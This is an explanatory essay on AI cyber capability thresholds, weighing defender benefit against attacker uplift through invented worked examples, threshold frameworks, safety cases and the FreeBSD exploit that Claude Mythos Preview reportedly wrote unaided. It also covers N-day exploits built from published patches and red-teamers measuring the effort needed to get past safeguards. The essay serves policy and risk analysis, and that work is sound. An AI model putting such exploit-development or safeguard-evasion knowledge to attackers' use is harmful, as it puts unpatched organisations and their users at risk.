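# Weighing defender benefit against attacker uplift when deciding whether an AI model's cyber capability is acceptable

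## How cyber capability thresholds work and where defender benefit can enter

A cyber capability threshold is a specified level of skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. When an AI model reaches that level, its developer has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it. AI companies began publishing these thresholds in 2023 because a model that can break into computers helps criminals and hostile states.

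The same model also helps the people who defend those computers find and repair flaws first, so a rule that keeps the ability from attackers can keep it from defenders too. Developers and their critics disagree about whether the expected help to defenders should raise the level of skill that counts as unacceptable, or justify releasing a model that has already reached that level.

### The life of a software flaw

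A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of the mistake. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026) describes six stages in a flaw's life cycle: creation, discovery, disclosure, exploitation, patch release, and disappearance. The stages do not always come in that order. While the people responsible for the software don't know about a flaw, it is a zero-day and has no patch.

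A flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system common on servers, went through most of this process in the spring of 2026. For 17 years, FreeBSD had contained code that copied part of an incoming message into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it would fit. An attacker who sent an overlong message could take over the machine. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found the error and wrote a complete exploit for it, with no human help after the first request.

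Anthropic's public record of the case, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, gives the dates. Anthropic reported the flaw to FreeBSD's maintainers on March 19, and they acknowledged the report the same day. On March 24, the FreeBSD developer markj (2026) wrote the fix in *rpcsec_gss*, adding one length check. Two days later, FreeBSD (2026) published a security advisory and the patch together. Anthropic kept its detailed report sealed until June 2.

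In coordinated disclosure, the finder warns the vendor privately, and the vendor gets a fixed period to prepare a patch before anything becomes public. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) calls this the de facto practice today.

Until that private report, an attacker would have done the same work and wanted the same exploit. The researchers asked for exploits to learn which flaws were serious. From the source code alone, they might have assumed that a standard protection made this flaw harmless, and only the attempt to exploit it showed that the protection did not apply. Carlini and colleagues add that Anthropic did not train the model specifically to exploit flaws. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at patching.

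For a while, models can still be better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 was good at finding and fixing flaws, but it turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times on the same test.

A patch protects a server only once it is installed. FreeBSD's advisory offered no workaround, so every owner of an affected server had to update and reboot. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the mistake. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the patch a roadmap to the bug. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that many machines still have, and the patch gap is the time those machines remain unpatched.

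Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The model built eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour. If an attacker had started when that patch became public, the exploit would have been ready 18 days before Mozilla released the Firefox version containing the patch. A real attack needs further steps, such as finding targets and avoiding detection, but writing the exploit used to be the step that took scarce experts weeks.

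Defenders are slower because patches take time to test and install. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that most attacks use known flaws that companies have not yet patched. IT teams often test a patch first in case it crashes something, and many patches require downtime. Even with Microsoft's automated patching service, which Xiao and colleagues use as an example of fast patching, a Windows patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices.

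The benefit of finding a flaw first depends on patch coverage, the share of affected systems that have the fix installed. Patch coverage is hard to observe. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7% of them. They could not calculate installation dates because each organisation keeps its own. A developer can count the flaws its model finds much more easily than the break-ins that installed patches prevented, and the two numbers may differ greatly. In April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Anthropic's researchers had found with Mythos Preview.

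### Capability, risk and outcome thresholds

The most direct way to limit danger is to set a risk threshold, a maximum level of expected harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Other industries also use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

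A capability threshold describes what the model can do, such as find and exploit zero-days in well-protected systems without human help. An outcome threshold describes a harmful event, and the developer assesses how much the model would help bring it about. One of Meta's outcome thresholds is the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network. Some rules also use the amount of computation used in training, but this is such a rough indicator of danger that Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter.

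Developers mostly chose capability thresholds because they can test them. They can run a model against a practice system and see whether it gets in. Risk is harder to estimate because a developer would have to know how many attackers there are, what they want, how skilled they are and how well their targets defend themselves. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know their models while governments hold the intelligence on attackers. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives much the same reason.

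According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of twelve published company policies contained capability thresholds. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should also define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities.

A developer first works out how a serious attack would unfold and which steps now hold attackers back. It then sets the threshold at the ability that would remove those obstacles, and tests each new model with hacking puzzles, simulated networks and human experts. No single test is conclusive, so people weigh the results together to decide whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards such as trained refusals, monitoring and account checks, and tests whether they work.

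Crossing a capability threshold therefore usually triggers safeguards and only sometimes a ban. OpenAI's framework has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

Koessler and colleagues recommend combining the approaches. A company would decide how much risk it accepts, use that to set its capability thresholds, and then use those thresholds to make day-to-day decisions. On this view, a capability threshold stands in for an earlier judgement about risk, which may already include an estimate of benefits.

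### Uplift, residual risk, marginal risk and net risk

An imagined case helps distinguish four quantities. Suppose attackers cause $100 million of damage a year to one country's hospitals with their current tools. A developer has built Model X, which finds and exploits flaws in hospital software.

Attacker uplift is the extra harm attackers can do with the model, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. If attackers could cause $100 million of damage with those other tools and $140 million with unrestricted use of Model X, the uplift is $40 million. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability uplift, where more people become able to launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where attacks become faster and more numerous. It proposes measuring both by how much costs fall at the stages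 of an attack that used to be expensive. An example of such a cost is the roughly $2,000 it took for Mythos Preview to write each Windows exploit for Xiao and colleagues.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. If Model X's refusals and monitoring stop three quarters of the $40 million in added harm, the residual risk is $10 million.

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) builds a framework around this idea for models that anyone can download. If Model X is released with its safeguards under current conditions, its marginal risk is $10 million, the same as its residual risk. But suppose a rival has already released an equally capable downloadable model without safeguards. Attackers are now causing $140 million of damage,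 and anyone Model X turns away uses the rival's model. Model X's marginal risk drops to about zero, even though the hospitals are worse off than before and no defender has gained anything.

Marginal risk therefore needs careful handling. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which many releases each add a little risk until the total becomes unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues point out that nobody has settled which baseline to use. If a company may include the models it expects from competitors in that baseline, every company can justify behaving recklessly by assuming the others will.

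Net risk is the change in total expected harm after both attackers and defenders have used the model. Suppose again that Model X has no rival, and that defenders use it to find and patch flaws that would have led to $25 million of damage. With safeguards in place, attackers add $10 million, so total damage falls from $100 million to $85 million and the net risk is minus $15 million. Netting means subtracting the benefit from the added harm and deciding by the result. The marginal risk is still $10 million, because marginal risk need not count any benefit.

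People confuse marginal risk with net risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a model that only replicates cheap existing capabilities as having minimal "net added risk", but it compares the model only with existing tools and doesn't subtract any benefit. Showing that marginal risk is low requires evidence of what attackers already have, while showing that net risk is low requires evidence of what defenders will actually do, including whether they will install patches.

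### Four points at which benefit can enter

The Frontier Model Forum writes that firms must weigh defender benefits when making threshold determinations and choosing safeguards. That leaves open where in the process the benefit should count, which matters a great deal. The table applies the same estimate, $25 million of averted damage from Model X, at each of four points. All the figures are invented.

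| Entry point | What the developer decides | Attackers add | Defenders avert | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the threshold | Which abilities call for safeguards | $40m | $25m | +$15m |
| Judging the crossing | Whether Model X has reached the threshold | $40m | $25m | +$15m |
| Accepting residual risk | Whether the harm left after safeguards is tolerable | $10m | $25m | −$15m |
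| Granting access | Who may use the full ability | $2m | $12m | −$10m |

The developer *draws the threshold* before Model X exists. Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify a less strict threshold. Suppose the developer reasons that models able to exploit hospital software will avert $25 million of damage, so it raises its threshold to models that can break into the best-defended systems. Model X now falls below the threshold. If the developer then leaves off the safeguards that its rules no longer require, attackers get the full $40 million of uplift. The $25 million benefit is large enough to outweigh the risk that remains with safeguards, but not the risk without them.

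The new threshold also covers every later model that falls below it, whether or not that model helps hospitals. The advantage of counting defender benefit at this stage is that the threshold is set in advance. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that limits fixed beforehand guard against this.

With *judging the crossing*, the written threshold stays the same. Model X produces the exploits that the threshold describes, but the developer's assessors conclude that it does not "significantly" help attackers, because defenders will patch first. The result for Model X is the same as if the threshold had moved, but the assessors judge each later model afresh, and outsiders see no change in the rule.

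How much defender benefit can count depends on the threshold's wording. If a threshold describes only an ability, such as writing a certain exploit, defender benefit can't affect whether a model meets it, because later patching doesn't change whether the model can write the exploit. Defender benefit can count if the threshold mentions harm or defenders, as one of Meta's does by referring to exploiting flaws before defenders can find and patch them. Undefined words also leave room for it, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about what "significant" uplift means.

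Defender benefit can enter at the point of *accepting residual risk*. Suppose everyone agrees that Model X has crossed the threshold, and $10 million of expected damage remains after safeguards are applied. The developer would normally tolerate only $5 million, but it releases the model anyway because of the estimated benefit to defenders.

Defender benefit can also affect how strict the safeguards are. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) states that no system can completely prevent cyber misuse without severely affecting defensive uses. A developer that wants to turn away fewer defenders may loosen its filters, which raises the residual risk. The release is worthwhile on the figures in the table, but not if hospitals install patches slowly and the true benefit is $8 million.

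*Granting access* uses the estimate to choose recipients. The developer keeps its ordinary limit of $5 million and gives the strongest cyber abilities only to verified defenders, such as the makers of hospital software. OpenAI announced tiered access like this in December 2025. In the example, these defenders deliver $12 million of the benefit, while stolen accounts and dishonest insiders cause $2 million of damage. Attackers gain far less than under a general release, but $13 million of possible protection is lost. Some of that loss would fall on small organisations, because the Frontier Model Forum notes that they may lack the staff to get through vetting.

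There are four main positions on which of these uses of benefit are legitimate. The first holds that a developer should decide whether the risk is acceptable from the model's capability and safeguards alone, without counting defender benefit. The second holds that a developer should judge net risk, and so should release a model when it expects total harm to fall as a result. The third holds that a developer may use benefit to decide who gets access to a dangerous capability, but never to decide how much risk the public bears. The fourth rejects offsetting risk with benefit as a loophole, because outsiders cannot check the estimate of benefit and a company that wants to release a model can always make the estimate large enough.

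## The case for judging capability and safeguards alone

A developer who judges capability and safeguards alone asks whether a new model has reached the capability threshold and, if so, whether the safeguards bring the remaining risk under a fixed limit. The five arguments for leaving defender benefit out of both judgments concern testing, commitment, incentives, fairness and rare disasters.

### Testing ability and forecasting benefit

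A capability test produces a result before a model is released. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collected results from one simulated company network, which takes 32 steps to take over. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, got halfway on average and never finished. Two months later, GPT-5.5 finished two of its ten attempts, and Mythos Preview finished six of ten.

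Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold based on this test, under which a model needs stronger safeguards once its rate of complete success is distinguishable from zero. The rule specifies beforehand how many attempts the model gets, what software surrounds it and how much text it may process, because models succeed more often when they are allowed more attempts or more text. The rule also accounts for chance. For example, two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%. Even the low end of that range is above zero, so the model has reached the threshold.

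Estimating defender benefit requires predicting which defenders will use the model, which of the flaws they find attackers would otherwise have exploited, and how many owners will install the patches in time, which is hard to establish even afterwards. Anterola and colleagues modeled the expected harm from attackers, but they set the benefit to defenders at zero and call the result "gross, not net". They consider a matching model of defender benefit necessary future work. Their threshold does not depend on the harm estimate either, and they would keep it if the dollar figures changed.

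A capability test does not fully measure risk. The Frontier Model Forum notes that simulated networks usually have no defenders fighting back. But outsiders can repeat the test before anyone is harmed, as the UK government's AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview, whereas nobody can check in advance how many break-ins a model will help defenders prevent next year.

### Commitments and incentives

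In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the companies adequately reduced them. They also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached those thresholds, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) points out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces this kind of red line to arms control and to the ethics of absolute constraints, meaning rules that good consequences do not override. For example, a state that has signed a ban on a weapon may not use it even if it expects that doing so would end a war sooner.

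A commitment loses this force if its author can reinterpret it after seeing the test results. Something close to this happened with Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic conceded in its April 2026 test report on Claude Opus 4.7 that, on a literal reading of the threshold, the model and "many models already" gave the significant help it describes. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, because the literal reading did not match the risks it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the wording.

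Anthropic may have been right that the wording was bad, but a reader who relied on the published text would have expected the opposite result. Defender benefit played no part in that decision. If a developer is also allowed to count benefit, it has another way to reach the answer it wants, and it is doubtful that anyone could prove its estimate wrong.

The developer also makes money from the release. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes how project promoters compete for scarce funds, which makes it rational for them to stress benefits and play down costs and risks. Landowners, unions, local politicians and consultants all gain from a project whose forecasts look favorable, so the people closest to the numbers have little reason to correct them. An AI company racing its rivals to release a model is in much the same position.

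The same incentive can distort capability tests. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, warn that testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly. Koessler and colleagues add that any limit on risk gives companies an incentive to produce low risk estimates. Leaving benefit out removes one especially uncertain number from the decision and leaves test results that an outside institute can try to reproduce, but it doesn't make a developer honest. Koessler and colleagues would rather regulators set the limits, since regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies.

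### Who bears the harm

Netting benefit against harm treats a dollar saved at one hospital as making up for a dollar lost at another. Suppose Model X, the invented model from the previous section, is released with safeguards. Defenders use it to prevent $25 million of damage, all at a large hospital chain that installs patches within days, and attackers use it to cause an extra $10 million, all at rural clinics with old software that nobody updates. Total damage falls by $15 million, but the clinics, which never agreed to the exchange and aren't compensated, are $10 million worse off.

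Koessler and colleagues call such risks externalities, meaning that a company's activity imposes them on the rest of society. They observe that limits on total risk rely heavily on the principle of utility, which concerns general welfare, and that regulators sometimes correct for this. For example, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons. Some other rules for accepting risk depend on whether the people affected have consented.

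However, risk managers do accept some trade-offs of this kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes an established principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk may be acceptable if someone has achieved an equal or greater reduction in risk elsewhere. The patients of the large hospital chain didn't consent to going without Model X either. The argument from fairness is therefore a good reason to limit how much harm any one group may bear, but a weaker reason to ignore benefit altogether.

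### Rare and very large losses

Expected harm is an average, so it can fall even as the worst outcome becomes more likely. Another invented example involves a model, Model Y, and a country whose hospitals face two kinds of attack. Ordinary attacks happen all the time and cost $100 million a year. A national shutdown, in which every hospital loses its computers for weeks, would cost $10 billion but has a 0.1% chance in any given year.

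Defenders use Model Y to fix common flaws, which cuts ordinary damage to $60 million. A few very capable attackers use it against old systems that nobody can patch, which raises the yearly chance of a shutdown to 0.4%.

| | Without Model Y | With Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damage per year | $100m | $60m |
| Yearly chance of a $10bn shutdown | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Expected shutdown damage per year | $10m | $40m |
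| Total expected damage per year | $110m | $100m |

Net risk is minus $10 million, so a developer who decides by the average would release Model Y. But the release raises the chance of at least one shutdown over ten years from about 1% to about 4%. In nearly all of those years, the release will look like a success because the hospitals save $40 million and there is no shutdown.

Some regulators refuse this trade. According to Koessler and colleagues, the Dutch limit on the yearly probability of a nuclear accident is one in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people and one in ten million for one that kills 100. An accident ten times as deadly must therefore be a hundred times less likely, whereas a rule based on expected deaths would require it to be only ten times less likely. If the hospitals' regulator capped the chance of a shutdown at, say, 0.2% a year, Model Y would fail no matter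 how much it saved on ordinary attacks.

Anterola and colleagues' harm model shows how this could happen with real attackers. They estimate that giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year worldwide. Nearly three quarters of that comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where they think defenders' AI is most mature. If defenders cancelled half of this part, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if they cancelled all of it, about $18 billion would remain, from attackers ranging from ransomware gangs to states. These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not measure it, because Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs, including the split between common and skilled attacks.

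Supporters of netting can fairly reply that they don't have to use a plain average. They could count a shutdown as several times worse than its dollar cost and then subtract as before, so the argument doesn't rule out every kind of netting. But the extra weight makes the answer depend even more on the yearly chance of a shutdown, which is the number people know least about. Even on the plain average, Model Y would lose its whole advantage if it raised that chance to 0.5% instead of 0.4%. Those rates amount to one shutdown in 200 years and one in 250, and no country has the records to tell them apart.

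### The cyber inability safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The simplest version for AI is the inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as a developer's argument that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries.

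Goemans and colleagues worked out a template for cyberattacks. The developer starts with a broad claim and breaks it down until test results can support it:

1. The developer claims that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. It can list and test the conventional ones. For novel attacks, it promises to watch for them after release, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the model offline in an emergency.
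3. For conventional attacks, it describes scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technically trained person with no security background finds and exploits flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer begins with the easiest scenarios, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.
4. It turns each scenario into tasks it can score, such as one set of hacking puzzles for finding flaws and another for exploiting them. It also sets a limit for the score. In the example, the model must not raise the non-expert to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity.
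5. It runs the tests and shows that it tried hard to bring out the model's full ability, with good prompts, hacking tools and extra training.

If the scores stay below the limit, the argument is that the model can't do the tasks and therefore can't help in the scenarios, so it poses no unacceptable risk from conventional attacks. This holds even without safeguards, and nobody has to estimate how many flaws defenders would fix. Goemans and colleagues deliberately leave out benefits because they assume that whoever set the acceptable level of risk already considered them.

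The argument has gaps even for a weak model. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so the developer may miss a scenario. A hostile state may also have private data on software flaws and use it to train the model to be more capable than testers found it to be.

In 2026, the inability argument failed for the strongest models at the level the template describes, because no developer can claim inability for a model that wrote a complete FreeBSD exploit by itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, states that once a model has dangerous capabilities, its developer needs explicit measures to prevent misuse.

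In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer can argue that its safeguards keep expected large-scale harm below a fixed limit. The developer pays testers to try to get past the safeguards, measures how much effort that takes, and estimates how many would-be attackers the effort would deter. After release, it repeats the tests and restricts the model before the estimated risk reaches the limit. The argument does not weigh the model's benefits, and Clymer and colleagues explicitly set aside the argument that freely downloadable models could make up for their danger by making society more resilient.

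This replacement loses some of the original's advantage because the developer now has to forecast how attackers will behave and how well the safeguards will hold. On Anterola and colleagues' figures, keeping the added harm to $1 billion a year would mean cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release gives them. Checking that would take data on stolen accounts, false identities and evaded filters, some of which may not be public. Ziosi and colleagues add that engineers designed safety cases for mature technology, and that a safety case can create a false sense of safety when risks are numerous and hard to model.

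The inability argument still applies one level up. OpenAI accepted that GPT-5.5 had reached High but presented its tests as ruling out Critical. A developer can keep arguing this way until a model reaches the top threshold, after which only the argument from safeguards is left.

### Whether risk thresholds should count benefits

Scholars of risk thresholds mostly support ignoring benefits when a developer applies a threshold, but not when someone sets one. Koessler and colleagues note in a footnote that guidance in other industries often says to ignore benefits once a risk is above the unacceptable level. They take this to refer to using a threshold, and they hold that benefits should always count when defining it. Goemans and colleagues make the same distinction.

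Many industries build the distinction into a rule with two limits. Above the upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two limits, a company must keep reducing the risk until doing more would cost grossly more than it is worth. Meta's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is similar. If a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk, Meta stops development. Below that threshold, Meta weighs risks against benefits.

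How to count benefits when setting the limit is much less clear. To decide how much economic benefit justifies the risk of one death, maritime regulators looked at aviation and measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue misses many benefits to society. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty, because it handles public goods and unquantifiable harms badly. Raman and colleagues recommend building in a margin of safety, consulting many groups about where to set the limit, and erring on the side of safety when data are scarce.

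None of this supports the strictest version of the rule, which ignores defender benefit even when setting the threshold. That version needs another reason for putting the threshold where it is. One such reason comes from Anterola and colleagues, who put their lowest threshold at the point where models first complete a whole attack, because that is a visible change in what models can do. This is a reasonable basis for requiring safeguards but would be a poor one for a permanent ban, which would deprive defenders of far more and so needs a stronger justification.

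### Objections

The Frontier Model Forum points out that cyber capabilities which look alarming at first can become ordinary defensive practice as they spread. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, a system of AI agents that has found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software. A company that had set its threshold at finding zero-days automatically would now have to treat a useful bug-finding tool as a dangerous model.

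One reply is to define thresholds more carefully. Anterola and colleagues treat finding flaws and breaking into a well-defended network unaided as separate capabilities, so a model that finds bugs can cross the first threshold without coming near the second. Developers can also openly move a threshold for future models once everyone has the capability it describes. They can justify the change by arguing that the marginal risk is low, although this brings back the "boiling frog" problem. Until they move it, the main harm from an outdated threshold is that filters block honest security workers, since crossing a threshold usually triggers safeguards rather than a ban.

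The harder objection is that withholding a model also harms people. A developer that tolerates at most $5 million of added harm has to hold back Model X, even though releasing it would reduce total damage. Some hospital will then lose its computers to an attack through a flaw that Model X would have found. Its patients are harmed just as much as the victims of an attack carried out with Model X, though they are harder to identify. Koessler and colleagues recognise that a limit can be too cautious, and they treat the balance between too much caution and too little as one of the main choices in setting it.

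A developer that withholds a model can still release it later if the safeguards improve, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded or undo an attack. In the meantime, it can use the model in-house to find and report flaws, as Anthropic did with FreeBSD, so defenders still get some of the benefit. But other flaws stay open while the developer waits, and attackers may get an equally good model from someone else first.

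The objection is strongest when defenders patch quickly, safeguards hold and a disaster is no more likely than before. In that case, a developer who refuses to count benefit knowingly accepts more expected harm in return for a limit that outsiders can check.

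## The case for deciding by net risk

Supporters of deciding by net risk argue that a company that loses its data to criminals is harmed just as much whether they used an old flaw or a new AI model. They conclude that a developer should count both losses equally and choose the option with less total harm.

Withholding a model leaves flaws like the 17-year-old FreeBSD error unpatched, and it adds little safety if attackers can soon get an equally capable model elsewhere.

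OpenAI has publicly argued much of this case. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) opposes limiting cyber-capable models to a very small number of approved partners. In the paper's opening letter, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, writes that "attackers will not wait" and argues that the best way to reduce national risk is to equip trusted defenders faster than adversaries can adapt.

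That is an argument about total risk, but OpenAI follows it only in part. It also rejects unrestricted release and proposes vetting and monitoring that become stricter as a model becomes more powerful. A developer that decided purely by net risk would be willing to release a model to everyone if it expected total harm to fall as a result.

### A model of net risk

Expected harm over a year is the product of three numbers:

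expected harm = attack attempts × chance of success × loss per success

Releasing a model raises the number of attempted attacks, because more people can attack and each attack takes less work. It may also lower the chance that an attack succeeds, because defenders use the same model to find and fix flaws. Deciding by net risk means judging which effect is larger.

The figures in this example are invented. Before the model is released, attackers target a country's companies 1,000 times a year. One attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victim $10 million, so the yearly harm is $1 billion.

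A developer then releases Model Z, and attempts rise to 1,500 a year. Defenders use Model Z to produce patches, which lower an attempt's chance of success to 4% on patched systems, while it is still 10% on unpatched ones. The overall success rate therefore depends on patch coverage. If half of all systems have the patches, it is 7%.

| Case | Attempts | Success rate | Harm in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
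| No release | 1,000 | 10% | $1,000m |
| Release, 50% patch coverage | 1,500 | 7% | $1,050m |
| Release, 75% patch coverage | 1,500 | 5.5% | $825m |
| Release, 75% patch coverage after six months | 1,500 | 10%, then 5.5% | $1,162.5m |

With 1,500 attempts and $10 million of harm per successful attempt, the break-even success rate is about 6.7%, which keeps total harm at the old level of $1,000 million. If a release multiplies attempts by some factor, total harm falls only if the success rate drops by more than that factor. Here the factor is 1.5, and 10% divided by 1.5 is 6.7%. Model Z reaches that rate when patch coverage is about 56%, so with the same attackers, its release increases total harm at 50% coverage and reduces it at 75%.

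Delay in patching can also turn a net benefit into a net harm. In the last row of the table, nobody installs any patches for the first six months. Attackers make 750 attempts in that time at the old success rate and cause $750 million of damage. They make another 750 attempts in the second half of the year, when coverage is 75%, and cause $412.5 million. The total is $162.5 million more than if the developer had withheld Model Z. To break even within the first year, defenders would have to reach 75% coverage in a little over three months.

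From the second year on, harm is $825 million a year, so the delayed release costs $1,987.5 million over two years, compared with $2,000 million for no release. A developer should withhold Model Z if it counts only the first year but release it if it counts both, so anyone using this method should state the period in advance.

The example makes some assumptions that favor release. One is that attacks are spread evenly over patched and unpatched systems. Real attackers can look for unpatched systems, so harm depends on patch coverage among the systems they target. Suppose coverage is 75% overall but half of all attempts hit the unpatched quarter. The success rate is then 7% and harm is $1,050 million, the same as if only half the systems had patches and attacks were spread evenly.

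The example also assumes that Model Z makes attackers more numerous but no more skilled. If it raised their success rate on unpatched systems from 10% to 15%, harm at 75% coverage would be $1,012.5 million, slightly more than with no release. If it let them reach richer targets, an average loss above about $12.1 million would cancel the whole gain, even if their success rate stayed at 10%.

Other assumptions bias the estimate against release. One is that the average loss per successful attack stays at $10 million. Defenders can use a model to notice break-ins sooner and recover faster, which reduces that loss even on unpatched systems. At 50% coverage, Model Z would break even if the average loss fell to about $9.5 million.

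Deciding by net risk is useful because it shows what people disagree about. Someone who expects fast patching and someone who expects slow patching can accept the same formula, the same value for each dollar lost and even the same test results, and still reach opposite conclusions about Model Z. They can settle the disagreement if they can find out how quickly owners install patches, which they would have no reason to investigate under a rule based on capability alone.

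### Whether attackers will get the capability anyway

OpenAI expects advanced cyber-capable AI to become available worldwide because techniques spread, competitors adapt and open-source models improve. OpenAI is unsure whether democratic countries can turn a temporary lead into a lasting defensive advantage before attackers catch up. In December 2025, it already anticipated that misuse might be viable with any company's frontier model.

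The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* notes that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, criminals and state-associated groups are already using AI tools in their operations. OpenAI says attackers don't need the best models to cause real harm.

If attackers will get the capability anyway, a developer should compare a release with what would happen without it, rather than with a world that stays as it is. Suppose a rival will release an equivalent of Model Z in one year, whatever the developer does. Attackers and defenders will respond to it just as they would to Model Z, and patches will likewise take six months to arrive. The table compares three choices over three years.

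| Choice | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release Model Z now | $1,162.5m | $825m | $825m | $2,812.5m |
| Withhold it until the rival's release | $1,000m | $1,162.5m | $825m | $2,987.5m |
| Give it only to defenders until the rival's release | $775m | $825m | $825m | $2,425m |

The bad six months occur in both of the first two rows. Withholding Model Z only postpones them, and the country gets one fewer year at the lower level of harm, so releasing now saves $175 million.

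However, that saving exists only because harm eventually settles below $1,000 million a year. If patch coverage stopped at 50%, harm would settle at $1,050 million a year. Releasing now would then cost $3,375 million over the three years and withholding would cost $3,325 million, so postponing would be better even though attackers were certain to get the capability. The argument that "they will get it anyway" is therefore not enough to justify a release. If they will, the transition cost is incurred either way, and the decision depends on whether defenders are better off in the end.

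The argument also assumes that the developer's choice doesn't affect when the rival arrives, but a release can help competitors. OpenAI worries about theft and about distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. If releasing Model Z makes an unprotected copy possible, the developer can't use that copy to justify the release.

The last row has the lowest total because defenders install patches during the first year, while attackers still make only 1,000 attempts. The row assumes that no access leaks and that selected defenders can protect as many systems as everyone together could. These assumptions may not be quite true, but the row helps to explain why OpenAI can believe that the capability will spread and still oppose unrestricted release. A head start for defenders becomes more valuable as it becomes more certain that attackers will catch up.

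### Whether finding flaws reduces harm

In the example, patches cut the success rate from 10% to 4%, which can happen only if defenders fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. Computer security researchers were arguing about whether defenders do this long before AI models could find flaws. Rescorla's 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* compared what happens when a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw first with what happens when an attacker does.

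If a researcher finds the flaw and reports it, the vendor publishes a patch. Attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement and attack everyone who hasn't installed the patch. If an attacker finds the flaw first, they exploit it secretly until somebody notices. The vendor then publishes a patch, and the same public wave of attacks follows. But if the researcher stays silent and no attacker finds the flaw, the flaw causes no harm.

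Reporting a flaw therefore makes the public wave certain in order to prevent a secret period that might never have happened. Let p be the chance that an attacker will find the flaw independently. Reporting reduces expected harm only if:

p × (cost of secret attacks + cost of public attacks) > cost of public attacks

Suppose, with invented numbers, that secret attacks would cost $5 million and the public wave $10 million. Reporting is then worthwhile only if p is above two thirds. If owners install patches faster and the public wave costs only $2.5 million, the threshold falls to one third. Rescorla noted that attackers who quickly build exploits from patches push the cost of the public wave back up, and AI models can now build such exploits within an hour.

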